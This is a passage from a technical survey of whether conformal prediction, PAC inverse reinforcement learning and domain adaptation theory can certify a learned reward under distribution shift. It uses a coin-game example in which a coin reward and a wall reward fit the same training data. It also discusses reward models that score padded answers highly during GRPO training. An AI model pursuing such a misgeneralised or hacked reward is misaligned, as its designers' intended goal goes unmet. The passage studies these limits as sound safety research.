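Liu and colleagues demonstrate the bias in a simulation with 48 prompts, a correct Bradley–Terry model and known rewards. They measure the shortfall in reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. As the number of unlabelled prompts drawn rose from 128 to about a million, the average shortfall fell from 5.66 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵. Its limit was 2.66 × 10⁻⁵, so more prompts would have made almost no difference. The remaining shortfall is tiny here, but they also construct a case with a single prompt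 in which it stays above a fixed positive level for every sample size, even with unlimited calibration data. The bias comes from the choice of α and γ.

Dropping the reward sets and guarding against every possible distribution of rankings works much worse. In a simulation with known rewards on eight Nectar prompts, this approach left the model at 50% accuracy on pairs, no better than guessing, while LatentCP-DPO reached 81%.

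### Learning from decisions

People also reveal what they want through their decisions, such as the route a driver takes. Inverse optimization looks for the costs or rewards that would make those decisions optimal. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) add a coverage guarantee in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*. They assume that each driver minimises a perceived cost, which is a noisy version of the true cost, and that the drivers and their trips are drawn independently from one distribution.

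The method starts with a single estimate of the cost weights, such as the cost of each road. For each calibration decision, it finds the weights closest in angle to this estimate that would make the decision optimal, and records the angle between the two. It sorts these angles and picks a threshold by rank, much as split conformal prediction does with scores. The final set contains all weights whose angle from the estimate is within the threshold.

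If the chosen level is 90%, the theorem guarantees at least a 90% probability that the set contains a weight vector that makes the next person's decision optimal. It does not guarantee that the set contains the true weights, or even the weights this person had in mind.

The coin game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reward is a pair of weights, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. The intended reward R is (1, 0), and R′ is (0, 1). In ordinary levels, players run to the coin at the right end, which is optimal under both. If the initial estimate is R′, it explains every decision, so every calibration angle is zero. The method then returns a set containing only R′, which satisfies the theorem but excludes R.

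Lin and colleagues do bound how bad their recommended decisions can be under the true weights, but only by also assuming that the average perceived weights are close to the true ones and that the set explains the next decision with probability 1. The bound grows with the largest distance between two weight vectors that explain the same decision. R and R′ are √2 apart, the greatest distance possible for vectors of length 1 with non-negative weights, so the bound would be loose in the coin game.

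The method still worked well in simulations, where the true weights were known. With 1,000 simulated decision makers, it reduced the excess true cost of recommended routes by 20–30% compared with using a single estimate. When the task was choosing items within a budget, the reduction was 40–57%. Most of the improvement came from raising the chosen level to 50%, and higher levels didn't help further. A set can therefore lead to better decisions even if it is unlikely to contain the true weights. In these tests, the new decisions came from the same distribution as the old ones.

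### Reward labels during training

If people give ratings instead of choices, as in the work of Pan and colleagues, covering the next rating doesn't require a forward model. In one of their examples, a reward model scores four responses to a request for a brief tip. It gives 20 points to a padded, repetitive answer and 8 to a good one, and the average is 9. GRPO, the training method they build on, compares each response with the others in its group, so it would reinforce the padded answer and discourage the good one. Their conformal intervals are meant to limit this damage. A wide interval around the score of 20 would reduce the padded answer's influence.

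The coverage theorem assumes that the responses produced during training are exchangeable with the calibration set. *Range-GRPO* (2026) tries to correct for the shift that training causes by reweighting the calibration data. The interval for a padded answer may also be too narrow, because calibration sets how many segments of the predicted rating distribution each interval joins, but the reward model determines how wide those segments are. If that model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of answer, the interval will be narrow and the answer will keep its influence on training.

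Pan and colleagues also prove a result about coverage for individual responses, but it holds only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity. It also requires independent draws from one distribution, predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones, and a distribution of ratings with a single peak for each response. They leave broader tests of training with the intervals to future work.

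### What the results certify

LatentCP-DPO certifies a set of relative rewards for a new case if that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and the forward model is correct. The intervals of Pan and colleagues require only exchangeability, but they certify a range for the next reward label. Both guarantees hold on average over cases. Conformal inverse optimization certifies less about the reward, because its set only has to contain some reward that explains the next decision.

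LatentCP could in principle cover a whole reward function. Let θ be R, the designers' intended reward function, which is the same in every case. The pairs (X, θ) are then exchangeable whenever the pairs of clips are, so the designers would not need the sample of other reward functions that ordinary conformal prediction requires. With a correct forward model of how people choose, the set would contain R with probability at least 1−α. But LatentCP tests each candidate reward function only on the choices that candidate predicts for the new pair of clips. If the clips come from an ordinary level, R and R′ predict the same choices, so the set contains both or neither. The same is true of every other function that gives those two clips the same reward gap.

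Suppose the new pair comes from the level with the coin on a ledge. In clip A the character gets the coin, and in clip B it runs past the coin to the wall. A model trained on choices from ordinary levels may be 98% sure that people will prefer B. The conformal set would then contain only "B preferred", and with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05 every gap in the reward set would put B ahead by at least 1.10. People asked about this pair would choose A, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the intended reward, so the forward model is correct here. Both sets are wrong because the new pair is not exchangeable with the old ones.

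## What do PAC guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning certify?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert acting in an environment. IRL theory deals with sets of whole reward functions, so it avoids the problem of covering situations one at a time. But even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour leaves many reward functions possible. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations.

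### The feasible reward set

Many IRL methods choose a single reward by some extra criterion, such as preferring the one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives by the widest margin. More recent work estimates the whole feasible reward set, F, which contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates all its members. For action a in state s at time step h, the reward is

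r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action may lead. V can be any assignment of values to states, as long as it is zero after the last step. A is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the rest. With these rewards, an expert in state s earns V_h(s) on average over the remaining steps, and an action the expert would not take costs A. Metelli and colleagues also require all rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

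On ordinary levels of the coin game, setting V to 1 until the expert gets the coin and to 0 afterwards gives R. The step that gets the coin earns 1 − 0 = 1, and the expert's other steps earn 1 − 1 = 0 before it and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. A fatal jump also takes V from 1 to 0, so it needs a penalty of A = 1 to bring its reward to 0. The same choices give R′, because it equals R on these levels. Setting V and A to zero everywhere gives the zero reward.

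### How accurate is the estimated set?

A learner has to estimate F from samples. Metelli and colleagues measure the error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step. An algorithm meets their PAC requirement if its estimated set F̂ satisfies

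P(Hausdorff distance between F̂ and F ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

They prove that in the worst case this takes a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

for S states, A actions and H time steps. H³ becomes H² if the environment behaves the same way at every step. Sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many samples, and so does doubling the number of states when S is much larger than log(1/δ).

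Most of this effort goes into learning how the environment responds to actions. The main theorems even assume the expert's policy is known. To decide whether a reward is feasible, the learner must compare the expert's action with every alternative, including any that makes a good outcome slightly more likely. Because it must do this for all rewards at once, and a reward can assign high or low values to any combination of next states, the learner needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over next states, which explains the extra factor of S.

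Restricting the rewards would shrink F, but it can also make F much harder to estimate. In one of the paper's examples, rewards must depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to one of two states with nearly equal probability. If the first state's probability drops from just above a half to just below, the expert's choice becomes evidence for the opposite preference, and the feasible set moves by at least 1. The same problem can arise when rewards must stay constant over time, or when the expert's actions must beat worse ones by a minimum margin.

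### Inner and outer bounds from recorded data

Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner can query both the environment and the expert in any state, but often it has only recorded data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider a learner with two fixed datasets, one from the expert and one from another policy that may explore more widely. They require the expert's policy to be optimal only from the actual starting states, since the data can't show what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

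Even with this weaker requirement, no amount of data identifies F if the recordings miss part of the environment. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a two-step example. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a state worth 0, and action 2 leads either to the same state or to one worth 1. The recordings never include action 2, so even infinitely many of them can't be used to determine which. If action 2 leads to the state worth 0, an expert who chooses action 1 loses nothing, and this reward is feasible. If it leads to the state worth 1, the expert gives up a point, and the reward is infeasible.

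The learner can still bound F between an inner and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible in every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those feasible in at least one. The reward in the example belongs only to the outer set. *Offline Inverse RL* proves that these are the tightest bounds a learner can obtain from such data.

With finite data, even the parts of the environment that the recordings cover are uncertain. The paper's algorithm PIRLO handles this by considering a range of environments that probably includes the real one. It removes doubtful rewards from the inner set and adds them to the outer set, so that

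P(inner set ⊆ F ⊆ outer set) ≥ 1 − δ.

An empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards would satisfy this trivially, so the paper also proves that PIRLO's sets approach the tightest bounds as the data grow. In exchange, the sample complexity has an extra term that grows with H⁶. The algorithm can also classify a proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and the researchers tried this on highway driving data.

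If the intended reward R* makes the expert's behaviour optimal, it belongs to F, so the outer set contains it with probability at least 1−δ. This is the closest these methods come to a coverage guarantee. It applies to the whole reward function and, unlike ordinary conformal prediction, does not require a sample of other people's reward functions. The probability is over the trajectories that the policies happened to produce. The inner set, by contrast, may exclude R* however much data there is. If the only recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, every reward in the inner set gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, so none can represent an expert who gives up something now for a larger gain later.

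The Hausdorff guarantee is slightly weaker than coverage, because R* could be in F and still lie just outside F̂. But some reward in F̂ would then be within ε of it at every step, so for any policy π,

V(π; R*) ≥ min { V(π; r) : r in F̂ } − Hε.

The worst-case bound therefore still works after subtracting Hε, provided that R* is in F.

### Is the intended reward feasible?

These theorems certify that an estimate is close to F, or that F lies between two sets, but they don't prove that R* is in F. Whether it is depends on how the expert's behaviour relates to the intended reward. The methods assume this relationship, much as LatentCP assumes a forward model.

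Suppose the designers do record demonstrations on the level with the coin on a ledge, but the players never notice the coin and run straight to the wall. Their behaviour earns 0 under R when they could have earned 1, so R is infeasible, while R′ remains feasible. More recordings would bring F̂ closer to F, as the theorem guarantees, but F would still exclude R, the intended reward.

*Reward Compatibility* lists several assumptions researchers make about experts. They may assume that an expert is exactly optimal, that it chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best, or that it falls short of the optimum by at most a known amount. Each assumption gives a different set of candidate rewards for the same behaviour.

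Tolerating mistakes helps if the mistakes are small. Suppose instead that the players on the ledge level always go for the coin but fall into a pit 10% of the time. Under R they earn 0.9 on average, while a perfect player, who never falls, would earn 1. A method that assumes perfect play would exclude R, but one that allows a shortfall of up to 0.1 would keep it. Both would exclude R′, under which the shortfall is 1.

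### From a yes-or-no test to degrees of compatibility

*Reward Compatibility* estimates the expert's shortfall under a reward r, defined as J*(r) − J^E(r), where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward in the environment and J^E(r) is the expert's expected total reward. A reward is feasible for an optimal expert exactly when its shortfall is zero. The learner takes one proposed reward at a time and accepts it if its estimated shortfall is below a threshold.

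The main reason for the change is the amount of data needed to learn F in large environments. The paper proves that learning F can require at least one query to the expert per state, even in a class of environments with a simple linear structure. In the proof, the reward may depend only on which of two actions the expert takes. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every reward that favours it is feasible, but if the expert takes the second action in even one state, only the zero reward is feasible. The learner therefore has to check every state to rule out an exception. An exception has much less effect on the shortfall: with 1,000 equally likely states, one exception changes it by at most a thousandth of the greatest possible reward.

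The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates J^E(r) by averaging r over the demonstrations. To estimate J*(r), it explores the environment in a way that works for any reward it may later evaluate. With probability at least 1−δ, all the estimated shortfalls are within ε of the true ones. In the linear class, the number of samples depends on the number of features that describe each state and action, not on the number of states.

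This gives another outer bound. If the expert's true shortfall under R* is at most U, accepting every reward with an estimated shortfall of at most U + ε keeps R* with probability at least 1−δ. It also excludes every reward with a true shortfall above U + 2ε. The designers must know U in advance, because they cannot tell from demonstrations alone how well the expert performs under an unspecified reward.

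Whether a reward passes the threshold test also depends on its scale. Multiplying R′ by 0.1 leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but cuts its shortfall on the ledge level from 1 to 0.1, so the scaled version would pass the test that R′ failed. The paper considers the ratio J^E(r)/J*(r) instead, which is 0 for both versions of R′ and 0.9 for R. But adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio and not the shortfall, so neither measure is ideal.

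### A million ordinary levels

Now suppose the demonstrations come only from ordinary levels. By the calculation in *Reward Compatibility*, about 1,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's value under R and R′ to within 0.05 with probability 97.5%. But R and R′ are equal on these levels, so their shortfalls are equal too. If the expert is optimal, both rewards remain feasible even after demonstrations on a million levels. Allowing for mistakes doesn't separate them either, because any tolerance that accepts one reward also accepts the other.

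What F implies for the ledge level depends on which states the theory includes. If it includes only screens from ordinary levels, R and R′ are the same function, and the rewards in F are undefined on other screens. If it includes ledge screens but the game never starts there, feasibility as *Offline Inverse RL* defines it places no limits on the rewards for those screens. For any policy on the ledge level, F then contains a reward that gives −1 at every step. Assuming optimal play, F still covers R*, but its worst-case bound on the ledge level is as useless as the bound from the set of all rewards.

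In Metelli and colleagues' setting, the learner could resolve the ambiguity by querying the expert on the ledge level. If the expert goes for the coin and stays away from the wall, R′ is infeasible. Their guarantee covers unfamiliar states because the learner has already sampled them.

*Reward Compatibility* proves a related limit on choosing one reward from F. Even with complete knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy, no algorithm can always find a single reward that gives the correct value for every policy. If some policy visits none of the states the expert visits, F contains one reward under which that policy earns nothing and another under which it earns the maximum. An accurate F̂ includes a close match for each, but the demonstrations do not show which is right.

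### Other environments and other experts

A reward learned in one environment can also fail in another with the same states but different dynamics. Suppose a game's true reward is 1 for reaching a platform, and a jump always lands there. A learned reward might instead give 1 for the jump and nothing for reaching the platform, which makes no difference while the jump always succeeds. If a new version of the level puts a pit under the jump, the learned reward still gives the agent 1 for jumping. Researchers call this kind of change to the reward potential shaping. It moves reward between an action and its usual consequences without affecting which policy is best in the original environment.

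In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study when learned rewards carry over to new dynamics. Their experts get a small bonus for varying their actions, which gives each reward a unique optimal policy. Earlier work had shown that one such policy, if known exactly, determines the reward up to potential shaping. If all the transition probabilities can vary, the reward must be known up to a constant to carry over exactly. Two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can determine it up to a constant if their transition probabilities together satisfy a matrix rank condition.

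The rank condition is not enough with finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two states in which both experts want to be in state 1. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes, and in the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, but a learned reward with the opposite sign, which penalises state 1, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, optimising this reward leads to poor performance.

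They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the dynamics differ, based on the angles between the spaces of shaping changes that each environment allows. If two experts' environments differ enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts transfers approximately to any dynamics. A reward that nearly fits a single expert transfers to small changes in dynamics.

These results also assume that every policy has some minimum chance of visiting each state. Ledge screens violate this assumption if the training levels never contain them. Recording one expert on dry ground and another on ice would help distinguish a reward for jumping from a reward for landing, but if the coin were always at the right end, R and R′ would fit both experts equally well.

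Adding more demonstrators in the same environment has a similar limit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared maximum shortfall and keep only the rewards consistent with all of them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator spends enough time in unexplored parts of the environment and has a small enough declared maximum. But the theorems assume that no declared maximum excludes a target reward. If the designers overestimate one demonstrator's skill, the set may lose the intended reward, and later demonstrators cannot restore it.

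Kim and colleagues also bound the truly optimal policy's shortfall under any remaining reward. Suppose a mixture of the demonstrators has a declared shortfall of 0.02, and the frequencies with which it visits states and actions differ from the optimal policy's by a total of 0.1. On the paper's reward scale, the optimal policy's shortfall is then at most 0.12 under every remaining reward. They prove a second bound that does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Both bounds apply to the environment of the demonstrations. On ordinary coin levels, the optimal policy has a shortfall of zero under R′, so even a perfect result would leave R′ in the set.

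Demonstrations from a level that separates the coin from the wall can constrain behaviour much more widely if the designers also restrict the form of the reward. Suppose, as in the example for inverse optimization, that the reward consists of a weight w₁ for the coin and a weight w₂ for reaching the wall at the right end. An expert who runs to the coin on ordinary levels earns w₁ + w₂, so those levels show only that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. On the ledge level, the expert goes straight to the coin and earns w₁. Doing nothing would earn 0, running to the wall would earn w₂, and touching the wall before coming back for the coin would earn w₁ + w₂. If the expert's choice is optimal, then w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0.

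This excludes R′ and keeps R. The other remaining rewards penalise the wall by at most the value of the coin. Under all of them, it is optimal to get the coin on any level where the character can reach it, and to avoid the wall if possible. Demonstrations on one new type of level are therefore enough to determine what to do wherever the coin appears, but only because the designers assumed that the reward depends only on these two features. If it could also depend on the coin's height, the same demonstrations would not show whether a coin above the ledge was worth collecting.

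## What exactly fails when a concept has to be extrapolated?

Suppose the designers run split conformal prediction with 99 calibration screens and α = 0.1, using a model that gives "success" a probability of 1 when the character is at the right end of the level and 0 otherwise. On ordinary levels the coin is also at the right end, so the correct label always has a nonconformity score of 0. The threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 zeros, which is 0, so every new screen gets a one-label set, {1} at the right end and {0} everywhere else.

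These sets are always correct on ordinary levels. On the ledge level, they are wrong when the character touches the coin, where the correct label is 1 and the set is {0}, and when the character has run past the coin to the wall, where the correct label is 0 and the set is {1}. R and R′ disagree on such screens, and coverage there is 0% despite the nominal 90% guarantee. If such screens make up a share ρ of the new screens, overall coverage is 1 − ρ, which falls below 90% once ρ exceeds 10%.

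Lowering α doesn't help. With α = 0.01 the threshold is the 99th smallest score, which is still 0, and any smaller α gives {0, 1} for every screen, including the ordinary ones. More calibration screens would only add more zeros. A model that expresses uncertainty can also fail. If it gives each label a probability of 50% whenever the coin is out of place, both labels score 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the set is empty. The designers could at least notice an empty set, but it doesn't contain the correct label.

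### The step that breaks

Only one step of the rank proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* depends on where the new case comes from. That step is the inference that if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too.

That step fails on the ledge level. All 99 calibration scores are 0 and the new screen's correct label scores 1, so its rank must be 100. The probability that its rank is at most 90 is therefore 0 instead of 90/100.

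The designers can't detect this, because computing the new score requires the correct label. They can tell that the screen looks unfamiliar, but not whether the set is wrong. A level with a blue coin at the right end would also look unfamiliar, and the same model would label it correctly.

### Two worlds with the same data

A better model or score might label the ledge level correctly, but no method can guarantee this from ordinary levels alone. The training levels and their labels would be the same whether the designers intended R, the coin reward, or R′, the wall reward. But when the character is at the wall and the coin is still on the ledge, the correct label is 0 under R and 1 under R′.

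A method receives the same data and the same screen in both worlds, so it outputs each possible set with the same probability in both. If it has 90% coverage for this screen in the coin world, its set contains 0 at least 90% of the time. If it also has 90% coverage in the wall world, its set contains 1 at least 90% of the time. Each label is missing at most 10% of the time, so the set contains both at least 80% of the time. In general,

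P(the set contains both labels) ≥ 1 − 2α,

and a method whose output involves no chance must always include both.

The argument extends to more than two answers. If k worlds fit the data and each has a different correct answer for the new case, the set must contain k(1−α) of those answers on average. If the reward could be any number between 0 and 1, a valid set must cover at least 90% of that range on average.

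The same argument applies to sets of whole reward functions. Consider a function that equals R on ordinary levels and gives the lowest possible reward at every step on the ledge level. Some designers could intend this function, and their training levels would look the same. A method that covers the intended reward with 90% probability in every world must therefore include it at least 90% of the time. Whenever the method does, the worst-case bound for every policy on the ledge level is the lowest value possible. This problem affects the feasible reward set and any other method that offers the same guarantee from the same data.

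*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains why a learner can fail in a region that the training data never reach. If nothing constrains the labels there, two problems can agree on all the training observations but disagree in that region, and no learner can guarantee a low error on both. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that assuming covariate shift doesn't constrain labels outside the training domain.

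The designers could settle the matter by labelling one screen from the ledge level, but the method has only the data they gave it.

### A shift in the response alone

In the two-worlds argument, the new screen looks different from the old ones. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, shows that a guarantee can fail even when the inputs look entirely normal. In Fang's setting, cases arrive one at a time, and a method uses the past cases and the current features to issue a prediction set before each response arrives. The aim is to keep the probability of a miss below α for each individual set, with high confidence, under any shift.

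Fang's Proposition 3.1 applies to any method that produces bounded sets. According to the proposition, for any time t and any small ε > 0, there is a shifted process in which the past data and current features have the same distribution as before, but with probability at least 1−ε, the set at time t has a miss probability of at least 1−ε. With ε = 0.01, the set is at least 99% likely to miss in at least 99% of runs.

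The proof has three steps:

1. Because the sets are bounded, there is a number K such that the set at time t lies between −K and K with probability at least 1−ε.
2. Let the new response follow a normal distribution with variance 1, independent of everything before it, and move its mean so far out that the response lands between −K and K with probability at most ε.
3. The method has already fixed its set using data that the shift did not affect. Whenever the set lies between −K and K, the response therefore misses it with probability at least 1−ε.

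Only unbounded sets are safe against every such shift, so Fang aims to control the average miss rate over time instead.

The proposition does not apply directly to rewards that can only be 0 or 1, since every set of such rewards is bounded. But a similar construction works, in which the shifted response is a label the method's set leaves out, if there is one. A deterministic method then misses whenever its set does not contain both 0 and 1.

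When the learner's only input is whether the character is at the right end, moving the coin can cause a concept shift that monitoring the input would not reveal. If the character gets there as often as before but the coin is now always on the ledge, the input's distribution stays the same, but the set {1} never contains the true reward.

### Unlimited unlabelled screens

Designers often have many new cases without labels. For example, they could record a million screens from levels with moved coins before anyone judges which show a success. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask what such unlabelled data can add. They give the method the exact old distribution of labelled cases and the exact new distribution of inputs, and they require at least 1−α coverage for each label class separately.

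Their Proposition 2 compares two possible new distributions that share the same inputs and differ only in hidden labels. In the coin game, let m be the share of new screens on which the character touches a coin away from the wall, and let μ be the share that show ordinary successes. Suppose the remaining screens are failures in both worlds. In the coin world, the successes then make up a share m + μ of all screens, and a fraction

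θ = m / (m + μ)

of them are at moved coins. A valid method may miss at most a fraction α of the successes. Even if all its misses fall on moved coins, it must include "success" on at least a fraction 1 − α/θ of those screens, provided that θ is greater than α.

The inputs are the same in the wall world, so the method includes "success" equally often there. But touching a moved coin is not a success in that world, and the method could drop those labels without losing any coverage. Its sets are therefore larger than they need to be by an average of at least

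β = m(1 − α/θ)

labels per screen. If m and μ are both 0.2 and α = 0.1, then θ is 0.5. The method must include "success" on at least 80% of the screens with moved coins, which adds at least 0.16 unnecessary labels per screen in the wall world.

If moved coins are rare enough that θ is at most α, the extra penalty disappears. With m = 0.02 and μ = 0.2, about 9% of successes involve a moved coin, so a method can miss all of them and still cover 90% of successes.

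More unlabelled screens only improve the estimate of how often each kind of screen occurs, and that frequency is the same in both worlds. Han and colleagues stress that their result concerns unrestricted shift. An assumption that links the old labels to the new ones can rule out some of the possible worlds, and labelled cases from the new distribution can distinguish between worlds directly.

### Older limits on conditional coverage

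Statisticians knew before these results that some kinds of coverage cannot be achieved without assumptions. Vladimir Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*, studied conditional coverage, which must hold in each situation x, not just on average. If a method achieves this for every distribution and the response can be any real number, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every x that has probability zero on its own. When a feature varies continuously, every x has probability zero.

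If a prediction set must contain the correct label with probability at least 1−α in every situation and under every distribution, it must contain each possible label with at least that probability, because a sample almost never contains the exact situation in question. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* starts with any distribution P, situation x and label y, then modifies P so that each draw has an added probability ε of being exactly (x, y). Under this mixture, y is the correct label at x, so a valid set there must contain it with probability at least 1−α. But a sample of n cases contains no draw of the added point with probability at least 1 − nε. For n = 99 and ε = 0.00001, that is more than 99.9%. The method must therefore include y almost as often under P itself, and the difference disappears as ε shrinks to zero. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for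 every label.

This resembles the two-worlds argument but has a different cause. Here the old and new cases come from the same distribution, but no finite sample includes every point of a continuous space. If labels change smoothly with the features, nearby cases are informative, and a method can approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. Nearby cases don't help with the coin, because R and R′ agree in every case from the ordinary levels.

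Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine a weaker requirement of 1−α coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method can meet this requirement crudely by missing at most a share αδ of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one group, that group's miss rate is at most α. They prove that, with continuous features, no method that meets the requirement can produce intervals that are essentially shorter on average than this crude approach does.

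Suppose 2% of training levels have moved coins and the designers want 90% coverage on those levels without identifying them. The crude method sets the overall failure rate to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which requires at least 499 calibration screens. If no training levels have moved coins, the permitted failure rate is zero, and the method has to return both labels for every screen.

Barber and colleagues also show that useful sets become possible again if the groups come from a simple enough family and there are enough calibration cases. But this doesn't help with a group that never occurs in training, however many cases the designers collect. Even conditional coverage on the training distribution wouldn't protect such a group, because the definition ignores situations with a total probability of zero.

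### Lower bounds for domain adaptation

Computer scientists reached related conclusions about single predictions. In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled cases from a source distribution and unlabelled cases from a target distribution, and tries to predict the target labels. A standard bound has three terms:

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy measures how much the rate at which pairs of the learner's hypotheses disagree changes from one distribution to the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single hypothesis achieves on the two distributions.

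Let the learner's hypotheses be the labels that R and R′ give to each screen, and let d be the share of target screens on which they differ. They never disagree on ordinary levels, so the discrepancy is d. Since R is correct everywhere, λ is 0. The source error of R′ is also 0, which makes the bound on its target error 0 + d + 0 = d. R′ has exactly this target error, so the bound cannot be improved here.

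*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) investigates which assumptions a learner needs. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts, covariate shift together with a small λ is not enough, because the learner's error can still exceed ½ with a probability of more than ½. The coin example satisfies both assumptions but lacks a small discrepancy. Covariate shift together with a small discrepancy is not enough either.

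A learner can reduce the discrepancy by discarding the features that distinguish the two distributions, but λ may then grow. Suppose the learner keeps only whether the character is at the right end, which is true of half the screens in both distributions, so the discrepancy is 0. If the coin is never at the right end in the target levels, and the character never collects it, being at the right end means success in one distribution and failure in the other. Every rule based on this feature then gets at least half the screens wrong in one distribution, so λ is at least ½. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample with the same cause, in which the features look alike in both domains and the source error is small, but the distribution of features within each class changes.

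Failure means something different in these results than in those of Han and colleagues. A learner that must predict a single label fails when that label is wrong, whereas a prediction set can include both labels, which makes the set larger.

Some of the adaptation results also have a different cause, finite samples. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of samples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In some of their settings, however, most of these samples can be unlabelled target cases, and the number of labelled cases need not grow with the set of inputs. Unlabelled cases help there because the assumptions connect them to labels, a connection that is missing in Han and colleagues' two worlds.

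### Does the argument prove too much?

One might object that the two-worlds argument would make all learning impossible. Even for an ordinary level missing from the training data, some rule fits every observed label but mislabels that level. Yet people and machines do learn from examples.

For ordinary levels, exchangeability answers the objection without any assumption about which rules are plausible. If a model mislabels a tenth of ordinary screens, the chance that 99 independent calibration screens include none of them is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 1 in 34,000. A rule that is wrong only on a single unseen level could easily be missed, but it would hardly affect average coverage. So errors common enough to break the guarantee are likely to show up in calibration. Errors on the ledge level can be common after deployment but can't show up in calibration, which never samples that level.

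For unfamiliar levels, the theorems rule out a guarantee that holds in every world, but they don't imply that a learner will usually extrapolate badly. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* proves that if a representation is useful on one new domain, it does worse than a constant prediction on infinitely many others. But the proof constructs these domains by choosing labels that make the representation fail, and it gives no reason to expect such domains in practice.

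Han and colleagues tested how well calibration on old data survives real shifts, with a coverage target of 90%. The results with one threshold for all classes were mixed:

| Shift | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions performed by new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 3.85 |
| Human actions from a new camera view | 92.4% | 80.3% | 4.17 |
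| Human actions in a dataset from another sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.72 |
| Corrupted images | 83.8% | 38.7% | 2.56 |
| Clip art to real images | 98.1% | 19.2% | 1.56 |
| Sketches to real images | 97.2% | 45.6% | 4.88 |

Overall coverage stayed near or above the target in four of the six cases, though this was not guaranteed. Coverage collapsed with the new sensor, where the sets held only 0.72 labels on average, so at least 28% of them must have been empty. Overall coverage was high for clip art, but the sets missed one class about four times in five. The thresholds did not indicate which shifts would preserve coverage.

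A learner may also have good reasons to favour one world. Perhaps designers more often care about objects than about places, so that R is more plausible than R′ from the start. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | data) / P(R′ | data) = P(R) / P(R′)

because both rewards make the training labels equally probable. If the designers of the learning method begin with 19 to 1 odds in favour of R, they still have 19 to 1 odds after a million ordinary levels. A set containing only R may then deserve 95% confidence, but all of that confidence comes from the starting odds.

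Past success at extrapolating could support such odds. But a coverage guarantee based on it would require the designers to assume that the next shift is exchangeable with earlier ones. Even then, six shifts would be too few, because each shift counts as one calibration case and conformal prediction needs at least nine to give a non-trivial set at the 90% level.

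## Which assumptions about the shift restore coverage?

No method can guarantee useful coverage under every shift, so any method that restores it has to rule some shifts out. Some methods assume that the same situations occur after the shift, but in different proportions. Others assume a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one, or use what the designers know about the cause of the shift.

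### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose a fifth of the training levels take place at night, when the model is less sure of its predictions, and half of the new levels do. Each screen keeps its correct label, so this is covariate shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for such shifts by weighting each calibration case by the ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the frequency of situation x after the shift divided by its frequency before. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night screens and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for daylight screens.

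For a new screen x, the score of calibration screen i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The method assigns the new screen's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, to an infinite score because the screen's true score is unknown. It then adds up the weights from the lowest score upwards and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 1−α.

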